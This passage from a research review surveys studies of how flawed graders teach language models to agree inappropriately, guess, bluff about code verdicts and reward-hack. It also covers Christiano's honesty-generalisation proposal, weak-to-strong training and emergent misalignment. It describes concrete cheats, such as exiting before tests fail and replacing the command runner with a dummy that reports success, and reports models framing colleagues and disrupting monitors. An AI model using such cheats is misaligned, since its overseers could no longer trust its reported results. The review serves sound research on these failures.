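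Replacing people with a language model as the grader does not remove the problem, because somebody still has to write the rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, that sound desirable but could lead an automated grader to reward inappropriate agreement. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rubrics that emphasised these values and with rubrics that suppressed them. After 1,000 steps, the rubrics that emphasised them produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. That is a modest effect for values chosen because they were likely to cause trouble, and values chosen at random moved inappropriate agreement in both directions. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect without any training, raising inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models.

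### The arithmetic of guessing

A program that compares answers with known results can't be swayed by persuasive writing, but it also can't distinguish knowledge from luck. Suppose a model takes a test of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each. It has learned the answers to 70 and has no idea about the other 30. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the model scores 70 by answering "I don't know" to those 30, and 77.5 on average by guessing. Training therefore favours guessing, however unlikely the guess is to be right. By the definition of honesty given earlier, a best guess is still an honest answer, but it is misleading when the model presents it in the same way as an answer it has learned.

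The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty λ for each wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns on average

$$p - \lambda(1 - p)$$

and abstaining earns 0. Answering pays only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of one third, the break-even point is 25%, so blind guessing among four options gains nothing. With a penalty of 1 it is 50%, and with a penalty of 3 it is 75%. Statisticians know this as Chow's rule, after a paper from 1970.

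A penalty for wrong answers can also teach the opposite falsehood, which is to claim ignorance on problems the model could solve. Suppose a model is right on 70% of its problems and the penalty is 3. If it can't tell which problems it will get right, answering earns 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 on average, so it does better by always claiming ignorance, which earns 0. But suppose it can tell that it is 95% reliable on 60 of every 100 problems and 32.5% reliable on the other 40, which also makes 70% overall. Answering only the 60 earns an average of 0.8 on each, or 48 in all. Whether the penalty teaches a model to answer selectively or to give up therefore depends on how well it can tell which problems it will get right.

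Bottman and Oblomkov observed this kind of giving up in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), using a small model that solved 70% of a set of school mathematics problems before reinforcement learning. The break-even penalty for that success rate is about 2.3. The model came to answer "I don't know" nearly every time when the penalty was about 9, but it kept answering when the penalty was about 3, only a little above break-even.

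### When a checked reward teaches bluffing

Bottman and Oblomkov mainly study tasks where the grader can check one verdict but not the other, as with the code reviewer from earlier in this report. If the reviewer answers "buggy" and supplies an input on which the program fails, a test can confirm it. No test can confirm "correct", because a program that passes every test may still have a bug that none of them covers. In their experiments, Bottman and Oblomkov therefore give a reward of b for every verdict of "correct", without checking it, and a reward of r for "buggy" only if the failing input works. When the program is buggy, a model that bluffs by answering "correct" always earns b, while a model that honestly looks for a failing input earns r only if it finds one, which happens with probability p.

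Suppose p is 0.75 and both payments are 1. In a group of eight responses to one buggy program, four bluffs earn 1 each and four attempts earn 0.75 on average. The group's average is 0.875, so training makes bluffs more likely and attempts less likely. If r is 2, attempts earn 1.5 on average and training favours them. As a first approximation, honesty should survive if

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven conditions, with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters that reviewed Python functions, solved mathematics problems or judged whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. Among the cases that tested honesty, such as buggy programs, they measured how often the model gave the honest verdict. They defined a collapse as a run that ended with honesty at 20% or less, and no run with a ratio above 1 collapsed.

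Honesty also survived in some runs with a ratio slightly below 1, because p changes during training. Honest attempts become rarer, but they earn reward only when they work, so the model gets better at them. If p rises fast enough, honest attempts start to earn more reward than bluffs before the attempts disappear. On one set of logic problems with a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85% as p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87.

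To test whether improvement caused the recovery, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a system that rewarded honest verdicts at random, so attempts earned nothing extra for being right. The average reward was the same at the start. In nine pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine with random rewards collapsed, while five of the nine with the checker survived.

Sound programs complicate training because "correct" is the right verdict on them. Early in training, what the model learns from sound programs carries over almost fully to buggy ones, as if it had a single tendency towards one verdict for both. In runs on code with a ratio of 1.25, honesty therefore fell almost to zero before it began to rise. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained one model on buggy programs alone, honesty no longer dipped, but within 30 steps the model also called every sound program buggy. Rewarding bug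 reports too heavily had a similar effect. At a ratio of 3, the share of sound programs that two models labelled correct fell from 80% and 74% to 45% and 52% after 100 steps.

These side effects suggest that the models learned something more like Turner's local habits than honesty or a model of the grader. If they had learned to report what they judged to be true, they would not have started calling correct programs buggy because bug reports earned more reward. The reward changed their general tendency to answer "buggy" or "correct", and accuracy returned only as training on each kind of program corrected the overshoot.

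Bottman and Oblomkov also examined the internal activity of the models that had collapsed on the logic problems. Before reinforcement learning, they had fitted a probe, a simple formula that estimates from this activity whether a statement follows from the rules. After the collapse, given one statement that followed and one that didn't, the probe still scored the first higher at least 92% of the time. They conclude that the models still represented the truth and had stopped reporting it. But the scores of the statements that did not follow had also risen. With its original cut-off, the probe now classified 55% to 98% of them as following, as the models themselves did. The models' activity still distinguished the two kinds of statement, but it is less clear whether the models still represented the second kind as not following. In the study by Wen and colleagues, a probe fitted to a different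 signal did little better than chance.

Most of the thresholds are based on one or two runs, and the models were small and trained for at most 200 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov also built the flaw into the reward on purpose. They could have run hidden tests on every program, but they treat the bugs as stand-ins for ones that real tests would miss. Whether bluffing increases reward in practice would depend on how often real tests miss bugs and how well a leading model can demonstrate the bugs it finds.

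### Which goal did the flawed reward teach?

In all these studies, the grader rewarded the wrong thing on at least some prompts, and training moved the models towards it. Shah and colleagues would class this as specification gaming. These results show that language models learn from a grader's predictable errors even when error rates and training lengths are far from the theorem's ideal case. They don't show what the models would have pursued if the grader had made no errors.

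The wrong programs in the study by Wen and colleagues come closest to evidence about a goal. They passed tests that the judges wrote later and that the model had never seen in training, so the model had learned something broader than how to pass two particular tests. It may have learned to anticipate what a hurried person would check, or to handle ordinary inputs and neglect the rest, which requires no concept of a person. These two explanations predict different behavior if the judges are known to test only extreme inputs and the model is told so.

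Runs with sounder rewards do not settle the question either. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained models on logic problems and rewarded only verdicts with a valid proof, the models stayed at least 90% honest. A model that had learned to be truthful and one that had learned to satisfy the checker would both have behaved this way.

Sycophancy allows a more direct test. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that if users are right in most of the training comparisons, a model may learn to associate agreement with reward even when agreement was rewarded for good reasons. Experimenters could train a model only on conversations where the user's claim is true, then test it with users who are wrong. If the model agreed with them, the grader would not be at fault, because it would have rewarded agreement only with true claims. None of these studies ran that experiment.

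## Does truthfulness carry over to questions nobody can check?

Developers can avoid many grading mistakes by rewarding only answers that people can check. The model will still have to answer questions nobody can check, and developers then rely on its truthfulness carrying over to them. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), Christiano proposed a way to test whether it does.

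### An English-speaking grader and a model that knows French

The proposal starts from a language model like GPT-3, which has learned to predict both English and French text without a large collection of translations. Developers who speak only English want it to answer questions about French sentences. They can check answers about grammar in a textbook and answers about word meanings in a dictionary, but they can't judge tone, such as whether the speaker is angry or sad, beyond what the literal meanings suggest. So they train the model to answer accurately about grammar and definitions, and then ask it about tone.

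| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives accurate answers | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

A tick means that training has selected for that behaviour. The experiment tests whether a model trained for five of the behaviours in the grid also shows the sixth. Christiano took the grid from a talk by the researcher John Schulman, who suggested that models may generalise more readily when they only have to fill in missing cells.

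Experimenters can check the model's answers about tone by hiring bilingual speakers and using their judgements only in the final test. Christiano recommends comparing the model with a second one that did train on answers about tone. Comparing the first model's answers about tone with its answers about grammar would be less informative, because one subject may be harder than the other.

The top row of the grid is meant to separate dishonesty from ignorance. Angry and sad speakers tend to say different things next, so a model that predicts French well must make some use of tone. If it then answers questions about tone wrongly, it has failed to report something it uses elsewhere. The code reviewer example likewise assumed that the model could recognise the bug.

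In practice, models understand tone to varying degrees. One commenter on the proposal pointed out that training a model on correct answers about tone also teaches it more about tone and what people mean by the word. Suppose such a model gives coherent but wrong answers to 10% of the questions, compared with 17% for a model not trained on correct answers. The commenter was unsure what to conclude from such a result. Christiano would tentatively have called it a negative result.

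### Rewarding answers that are merely plausible

Christiano guessed that the simplest version of the experiment would fail, and that it would be much more likely to work if developers also trained the model to give plausible answers about tone. Graders who can't tell whether an answer about tone is right can still tell whether it addresses tone. For example, if the question is whether the author is angry or sad, the answer "*en colère* means 'angry'" only defines a phrase, while the answer that the word *fin* makes sadness more likely than anger does address tone, even if it is false. Graders could also compare the claimed tone with the literal meaning of the sentence, or ask about the same construction in several contexts and look for contradictions.

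A model that passes these checks either tells the truth about tone or has learned to make up convincing answers. It also has to tell the truth about grammar and definitions, so Christiano thought that telling the truth about everything might be the easiest policy left to learn. The checks would also show the model what kind of answer the developers want about tone, which it might not infer from training on grammar.

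Another commenter, who put the chance of a negative result above 80%, worried that training for plausibility would hide the failure by making answers much more plausible but only somewhat more accurate. Honest answers would pass the checks, but so would coherent answers that were often wrong, and answers anywhere between the two in accuracy.

Suppose, for example, that before plausibility training, 40 of 100 answers about tone are true, 20 are plausible but false, and 40 are obviously unsuitable. Afterwards, 65 are true and 35 are plausible but false. The model has become more accurate, but a reader who can't check the answers now faces 35 convincing errors instead of 20. Both before and after training, about a third of the answers that look acceptable are false.

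Christiano replied that a policy has to do a lot of work to stay coherent under thorough questioning, including understanding what the terms mean to people. He thought earlier failures of training for plausible answers were weak evidence on this, because nobody had seriously tried asking many questions about the same text and checking the answers against one another. The disagreement is about how many policies that give false but coherent answers would survive thorough checking, and how easy they would be to learn. Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

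The experiments by Wen and colleagues give the objection some support. Training against weak graders made the models' wrong answers more acceptable to the graders without making the models more accurate. But the models were not rewarded for true answers in neighbouring categories, which is the part of Christiano's proposal that was supposed to make honesty the easier policy.

### Why so few categories?

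Machine learning usually generalises better from a thousand varied categories than from three. Christiano nevertheless wanted experiments with three to five, because he thought developers would eventually face something like this:

| | People can answer quickly | People can answer with careful thought | Careful people err, but a thorough analysis catches it | People never get the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
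| Uses the information for other tasks | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives plausible answers | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives accurate answers | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

Developers can collect any number of questions within the first three columns, but moving to the fourth is a different kind of jump, and they have seen only two or three like it. An experiment with a thousand similar categories would test something easier. Christiano suggested several other ways to divide the questions, such as training on German and Spanish and testing on French, or training on sentences at school reading levels and testing at college level. If the results differed, he wanted to know why.

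He did not expect a model like GPT-3 to adopt the grader-simulating policy, although he thought that policy would eventually be a severe problem. If truthfulness failed to carry over in such a model, the cause would probably be more ordinary, and researchers could study it straight away. If truthfulness carried over well, the grader-simulating policy would remain the main reason for pessimism. It therefore matters, for every experiment of this kind, which wrong policy the model could have learned.

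### A small model as the supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, came closest to giving a model the chance to imitate its grader. They replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. They trained this model on correct labels for a task, and it then labeled new examples, getting some wrong. They trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. To get a ceiling for the student's performance, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. All of this training was supervised, meaning the models learned to reproduce given labels, with no reinforcement learning.

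They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would recover none of it.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained, and their training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude.

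| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Most successful change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | rewarding confidence raised it from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest difference in size |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models were close in size | passing labels through models of intermediate size |
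| Predicting which ChatGPT response people preferred | about 10%, almost never over 20% | further training on the conversations without the preferences added about 10 to 20 points |

Students did better than their supervisors in almost every case, so they had learned to do more than imitate them. But the results were worst on the third task, which produces reward models. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably scale poorly to models much more capable than people, although they did not run the reinforcement learning step.

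The students did copy some errors. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but the experimenters could identify that moment only by looking at the correct answers. Until then, the student was mainly getting better at the task, but afterward it increasingly fit its supervisor's mistakes. In many cases, students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 80, at least 10 of those agreements are on wrong answers. Some of these shared errors may not be imitation, since both models may find the same questions hard, and a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

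Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues caution that this result may overstate the prospects for honesty, because human graders' errors may be much easier for a model to imitate. Pretraining teaches models a great deal about what people think and say, including their mistakes, but it had not taught the students to predict the peculiar mistakes of a small language model.

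The most successful change on the language tasks added a term to the training objective that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. Students trained this way copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The method relies on the student's own predictions being better than the labels. If a model's most confident prediction on some question were what people would say, the same term would reinforce that prediction.

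Christiano had placed more hope in a series of short steps, and Burns and colleagues tried something like this on chess puzzles. The small model labelled examples for a slightly larger one, which labelled examples for a third, which labelled examples for the largest. This helped most when the gap between the small model and the largest was wide. In preliminary experiments, it gave only small improvements on the language tasks and none on predicting preferences.

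Later theory helps explain the pattern. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's errors, which depend mainly on how good the supervisor is and what the training objective asks for. It also finds that a student should not train for too long on a weak supervisor's labels. For one family of problems, and under certain assumptions, it proves that the student beats the supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree:

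$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{disagreement}$$

If the supervisor's error is 10 units and the student's disagreement with the supervisor is 3, the student's error is at most 7. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has no disagreement with it, so the inequality does not guarantee any improvement. Burns and colleagues note that a student that fits the supervisor's labels on unlimited data should become a perfect copy. Friedl and colleagues' theorem on learnable errors is the counterpart for reinforcement learning.

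### Correct answers to easy questions

Developers could instead keep the labels correct and use only questions that people find easy. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics. They measured difficulty in seven ways, including school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Their main model, Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, learned from eight or ten examples in its prompt or from supervised training on 160 examples. They used no reinforcement learning.

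The measure resembles the one for weak supervisors, but here the baseline is the same model with no examples at all:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{trained on easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{trained on hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

All three terms are scores on hard questions. The models usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the benefit of training on hard questions, but the share fell when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. In one test on college questions, it was 74% after training on eighth-grade examples and 57% after training on third-grade ones.

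Ten questions from a school science test can't teach a model college physics, so the model must have learned the physics in pretraining. This makes the experiment similar to Christiano's grid. Pretraining fills in the top row, and the examples only show the model how to answer. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples may encourage the model to answer from an internal representation of truth that doesn't depend on a question's difficulty. Another possible explanation is that the examples only taught the format of the test, so they checked this by using trivial questions in the same format. Performance still depended on how hard the examples were.

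The labels contained no systematic errors, so the models had no grader's mistakes to imitate. They could have learned to answer at the level of the examples, or to rely on cues that work only for simple questions, but mostly they did neither. However, experts had already written down an answer to every hard question, so a policy that simulated those experts would have scored as well as an honest one. Hase and colleagues warn that the result may not extend to unsolved scientific questions. They also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

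Developers may even do better by training on easy questions than on the hard ones they care about, if the easy ones are labelled more accurately. Hase and colleagues simulated labelling errors, assuming that people mislabel hard questions twice as often as easy ones. Once the error rates reached about 10% on easy questions and 20% on hard ones, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions than training on hard questions did. The simulated errors were random, so the comparison doesn't include the further harm from errors that a model can learn to predict.

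### Reinforcement learning with an easy-to-hard grader

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used reinforcement learning. They sorted competition mathematics problems into easy ones (levels 1 to 3) and hard ones (levels 4 and 5). They trained a reward model on only the easy problems to judge each step of a solution, then used it to grade a second model's attempts at both easy and hard problems. They hoped that the ability to judge solutions would carry over to harder problems better than the ability to write them.

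Their seven-billion-weight model reached 34.0% on a test of 500 problems, one percentage point more than the previous best of its kind, which had trained on all levels. The percentages for each level imply that the test had 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones, so we can convert the percentages into numbers of problems solved. The two starting points below differ in where the example solutions came from.

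| Model | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| First source, supervised training only | 67 | 32 |
| First source, then reinforcement learning | 108 | 39 |
| Second source, supervised training only | 105 | 39 |
| Second source, then reinforcement learning | 128 | 42 |

The headline result is in the last row, where reinforcement learning added 26 problems, 23 easy and three hard. In the other pair of rows, it added seven hard problems. Sun and colleagues chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on problems from all five levels, so answers to hard problems had some influence on the result.

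Grading the hard problems did not clearly help either. With another algorithm and the second source, the model solved 42 hard problems after practising only on easy ones, but 28 after practising on both, fewer than the 39 it solved before reinforcement learning. The model may have learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes on hard solutions, but a badly suited algorithm could also explain the drop.

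The reward model was more useful for choosing among finished attempts. In a separate programming experiment, Sun and colleagues trained a model and its grader on introductory problems. The larger of the two models they tested fully solved 10.7% of intermediate problems when the grader picked the best of 16 programs, compared with 3.3% when the model wrote only one. On competition problems, it solved 3% and none, respectively.

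In the reinforcement experiment, the model could learn the wrong policy of writing solutions that looked right to the reward model, a form of apparent success. But a wrong solution to a hard problem usually meant that the model couldn't solve it, and the experiment provided no way to identify the exceptions. In Christiano's grid, the top row would be mostly empty for the hard problems. The result is therefore better evidence about whether a grader's competence carries over than about whether a model's honesty does.

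### Preferring the typical answer

A model can also do well on unfamiliar questions for a reason that has little to do with the intended concept. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) looked for such cases in reward models. They built 69 pairs of training and test sets. They trained a model with supervised learning to judge which of two responses follows an instruction better, then tested it on a different kind of instruction.

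Some of the changes between training and test questions were large but not designed to trick the model. After training on Python programming problems, a version of LLaMA with 30 billion weights picked the better answer to 84% of questions about American history. Training on easy visual puzzles gave 75% accuracy on much harder ones. Results like these might suggest that the model had learned the general idea of following instructions.

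Other tests separated following instructions from features that usually accompany it. One instruction was to name an animal that barks without using capitals, even though capitals would earn $100. After training on ordinary instructions and exam questions, reward models often scored the response that used capitals higher. They also reproduced common human misconceptions, and scored accurate answers higher even when the instruction explicitly called for inaccurate ones.

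Clymer and colleagues found that a simple rule predicted many of these choices. The rule picks the response with lower perplexity, meaning the one whose text the pretrained model predicts better. Across the tests, the trained reward model agreed with this rule 70% of the time and was right 66% of the time. Many of the tests were designed to make it fail, so the 66% doesn't estimate its accuracy in ordinary use. But the comparison suggests that its preferences had at least as much to do with how typical the text was as with the instructions.

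However, the reward model had not simply learned the rule as a shortcut. If it had, it should have relied on the rule more after training on examples where the rule worked well, but the correlation was only 0.2. Clymer and colleagues think it may instead have learned to recognise features common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable or helpful character. They call their evidence weak, but this explanation would fit the view that later training mostly selects among characters learned in pretraining.

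Larger models did better on the changes that were merely large, but on average no better on the tests designed to expose a wrong lesson. They also made the same mistakes as the rule more often. This is evidence against the hope that the problem disappears with scale, at least over the tested range of 3 to 30 billion weights. Christiano had doubted this beforehand. He thought anyone who accepted a negative result in current models would need some reason besides greater intelligence to expect a positive one later.

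Clymer and colleagues then collected 15 of the hardest tests into a benchmark and compared seven training methods on it. When given examples from the test's own subject, the model could beat the perplexity rule by about 48 points. Ordinary training beat the rule by 4 points, and the best method, which worked with the model's internal activity, beat it by 12. Even the best method was close to chance or worse on six of the 15 tests.

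This wrong lesson is cruder than imitating a grader. An offer of $100 to the responder would not sway a person grading the question about the barking animal, so a reward model that predicted that person's verdict would have chosen correctly. The tests show the ordinary kind of failure Christiano expected, but not how often a reward model that avoided such failures would learn to imitate its graders instead. Clymer and colleagues also point out that a model could pass all their tests by imitating human judgement, because people can judge every answer in them.

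A reward model used for reinforcement learning also needs more than good average accuracy. Training favors responses that score highly, so the policy may learn to produce the few kinds of bad response that the reward model scores above good ones.

### Fallible characters and tampered measurements

In 2023, Alex Mallen and other researchers used supervised training to produce "quirky" models, which answered correctly when one character's name appeared in the prompt and made systematic errors when another's did. The errors were designed to imitate a fallible person, and the correct answers show that the model has the ability to get the questions right. The models were made to test whether the truth can be read from a model's internal activity while it gives the false answer. Because the researchers trained in both behaviours, the models can't show which one ordinary training would have produced.

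Fabien Roger and other researchers built text versions of the vault problem. A model learns to predict several measurements of whether something happened, but in some cases all of them are positive only because something has tampered with them. The task is to tell these cases from real successes, with reliable labels only for cases without tampering. Training was again supervised. The measurements serve as the grader, and the wrong policy is to report what they will show. This policy is closer to the human simulator than the errors in GENIES are, except that predicting measurements doesn't require modeling a person's beliefs.

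### Answers that no one has written down

Christiano himself gave a reason why a positive result in his experiment would have been hard to interpret. Pretraining text contains many honest explanations of French sentences, from textbooks, dictionaries and online forums, and far fewer convincing but false ones. Pretraining may therefore have made honesty the easier policy for French before the developers rewarded any answers. Honesty would not have this advantage on questions that no human can answer, because the pretraining text contains no honest answers to them.

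The grader-simulating policy would lose less when the subject was new to everyone, because the model could still use what it had learned about how people judge explanations, what they find convincing and where they stop checking.

The later experiments have the same weakness, which Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. They think it highly likely that simple science questions like those in one of their tasks had appeared in the pretraining text in some form. They expect knowledge that a model worked out for itself to be harder to bring out than knowledge it has seen people express. As a partial check, they used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise newer image models trained on unlabeled pictures. The newer models did considerably better than AlexNet, so a model doesn't always need to have seen the answers in pretraining to outperform its supervisor. But people can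 label these images easily, and nothing in the newer models' pretraining would have taught them what mistakes AlexNet makes.

Christiano suggested moving the experiment to a game. A model could learn StarCraft by playing it, with no text about StarCraft in its pretraining, so its knowledge would come from play instead of human explanations. Developers could then train it to explain to a person what was happening. For Go, he proposed questions such as whether a group of stones is alive or dead, which shape is stronger, or what the model expects its opponent to do. Developers would train the model to answer some of these accurately and the rest only plausibly, as with tone.

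## Does cheating on one task change behaviour on others?

Cheating might carry over to other tasks, just as accuracy can carry over from easy questions to harder ones. Suppose the code reviewer learns that answering "correct" earns a reward whenever the tests miss a bug. It may have learned only to bluff about code, or it may have learned to pursue reward on any task that has a score. Training may also have changed the character the model plays, so that it gives worse advice about medicine even though doing so earns no reward.

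Experimenters have to test a model on other tasks to tell whether it has learned a local trick, pursues reward in general, or has changed in character. A model with a local trick cheats only on tasks that resemble its training. A model that pursues reward in general cheats wherever it can infer what earns a high score, and behaves normally elsewhere. Bad behaviour that no grader would reward suggests a change in character.

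The kind of training also matters, because a model copies someone else's cheats in supervised training but has to come up with its own in reinforcement learning.

### Early evidence of transfer

In 2024, researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, on four sets of multiple-choice questions that gave the highest score to a bad answer. Two sets rewarded agreeing with a user's opinions or factual mistakes. A third listed the points for each answer in the prompt. The fourth rewarded something close to simulating the grader and choosing the answer it would score highest. In one example, wind blows leaves onto a gardener's raked sand while he isn't looking, and he asks whether the sand is still smooth. The model scored 1 for saying that it was, as he already believed.

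The training was a simple form of reinforcement learning. The model wrote five answers to each question, the experimenters trained it on the highest-scoring one, and they repeated this for 15 rounds. They then tested it on four new kinds of task, such as choosing between a correct program and one that only passed a faulty test. On average, it cheated 2.6 times as often as before the training. The increase was 19 percentage points for choosing programs, but only 1 point for a task where the model could hide an email complaining about its own conduct. Its written reasoning also mentioned the user's beliefs and how its answer would be scored more often.

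In a supervised version of the experiment, models trained to imitate cheating answers cheated 1.3 to 2 times as often on new tasks as the best comparison model. Training on well-behaved answers also increased cheating in most of these settings, so some of the increase in the reinforcement experiment may come from further training of any kind. At least half of the training questions rewarded cheating, far more than one would expect in ordinary training.

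### Emergent misalignment

All the new tasks in that experiment had a bad answer that would earn approval or a high score. Jan Betley and colleagues accidentally found a stranger kind of transfer, which they called emergent misalignment (first reported in 2025 and published again in 2026). They used supervised training to make GPT-4o write insecure code on Python tasks without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell to 47.4%.

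A control model trained on secure code for the same requests did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did a second control, trained on exactly the same insecure code in the assistant's responses, but with users asking for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The insecure code alone therefore cannot explain the broad misalignment.

Betley and colleagues suggested that the assistant's behaviour implies bad intentions only when nobody has asked for insecure code. This fits Marks and colleagues' view that a model treats training examples as evidence about the Assistant's character. An assistant that slips security holes into a customer's program is probably malicious, while one that writes them for a teacher is being helpful. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises the original work for its vague reference to a "malicious persona".

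Harmless training examples can also cause misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it too became misaligned to some degree. Popular tastes had no such effect. If character is still the explanation, the model must associate unpopular tastes with malice, which is possible but much less obvious than a link between insecure code and malice.

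In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues also used supervised training. They trained models on simple conversations in which the assistant cheats by gaming the way its work will be judged, and many of the tasks had nothing to do with computers. The models went on to cheat on new tasks, including more realistic ones and ones with more serious cheats. Some of the models, but not all, also became misaligned in other ways. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment and again found broad misalignment, but not after training on similar examples without cheating.

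It is less clear whether these models become misaligned in the same way. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes earlier work that found similar patterns of internal activity in separately trained models and used them to suppress misbehaviour across models. But in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models trained on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. They also warn that the usual tests rely on a few questions, give results that depend on the choice of judge, and can count a loss of ability as misalignment.

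The effect can also depend on trivial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but this was largely due to a difference in response length. Once the researchers removed that difference, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

### Cheating learned by reinforcement

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied models that learned to cheat on coding tasks from the company's own reinforcement learning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the design. The model first learned about possible cheats, either from its prompt or from training on invented documents such as news articles and blog posts. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks where these cheats worked.

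After the models learned to cheat, they behaved badly on unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious people. The invented documents did not increase misalignment before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that the rewarded cheating caused the increase. These results are the most direct evidence that cheating in realistic reinforcement learning can change a model's wider behaviour. But the tasks and model weights are not public, so other researchers cannot simply rerun the experiment.

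Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS. They used programming-contest problems with three possible cheats, one of which makes the program exit and report success before any test can fail. In one version, the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them under most training settings. In the other version, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented documents. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

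The table shows some of the runs with hints in the prompt that produced the most misalignment, and every documents-only run in which the model learned to cheat. The average covers six tests, including the two shown.

| Model | Source of the cheats | Average misalignment | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 32B | prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
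| GPT-OSS 20B | prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The change was narrower than the averages suggest. In the run with the highest average in the table, the test about framing a colleague contributed 10.8 of the 12.8 points. On open-ended questions like those in the original study of insecure code, the models in the table gave misaligned answers at most 3.5% of the time. The smaller Olmo model became slightly more misaligned even when it trained on the same tasks without any working cheats, so the cheating explains only part of its score. Unlike Anthropic's model, two of the four models became more misaligned from the documents alone.

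Golechha and colleagues tentatively explain why cheating had only weak effects on other tasks in some runs. When they penalised a model more heavily for drifting from its starting point, it more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem honestly and then cheated. They suspect that the model had memorised the cheat. If so, training would reinforce less of the reasoning about cheating that could carry over to other tasks. They tested this in only a few runs.

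In another 2026 experiment, researchers trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 by reinforcement on varied coding tasks with exploitable graders, without describing the cheats to them. Both models discovered cheats and used them more often on new tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it learned to swap the program that runs commands for a dummy that always reported success. Yet both models scored close to zero on Anthropic's six tests, except that Kimi tended to disrupt a monitor, as it had before training.

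Partway through training, the researchers tried to provoke broader misalignment by telling the models in an added prompt that cheating was evil and forbidden. The models briefly cheated less, then resumed without mentioning the prompt, and still did not become more misaligned elsewhere. Both models were capable of broad misalignment, however, since they developed it after supervised training like that in the insecure-code study.

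The models also didn't pursue reward very effectively. They cheated most on tasks like those in training, or where the scoring was easy to guess. In a maze task, they could have searched the files for the program that calculated the reward, but they rarely looked. The few times they found it, they exploited it. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a set of cheats and a slight tendency to prefer them over honest attempts. The researchers thought the results might also fit apparent-success-seeking, a general tendency to make work look successful whether or not it is. Longer or more varied training could have produced a stronger tendency.

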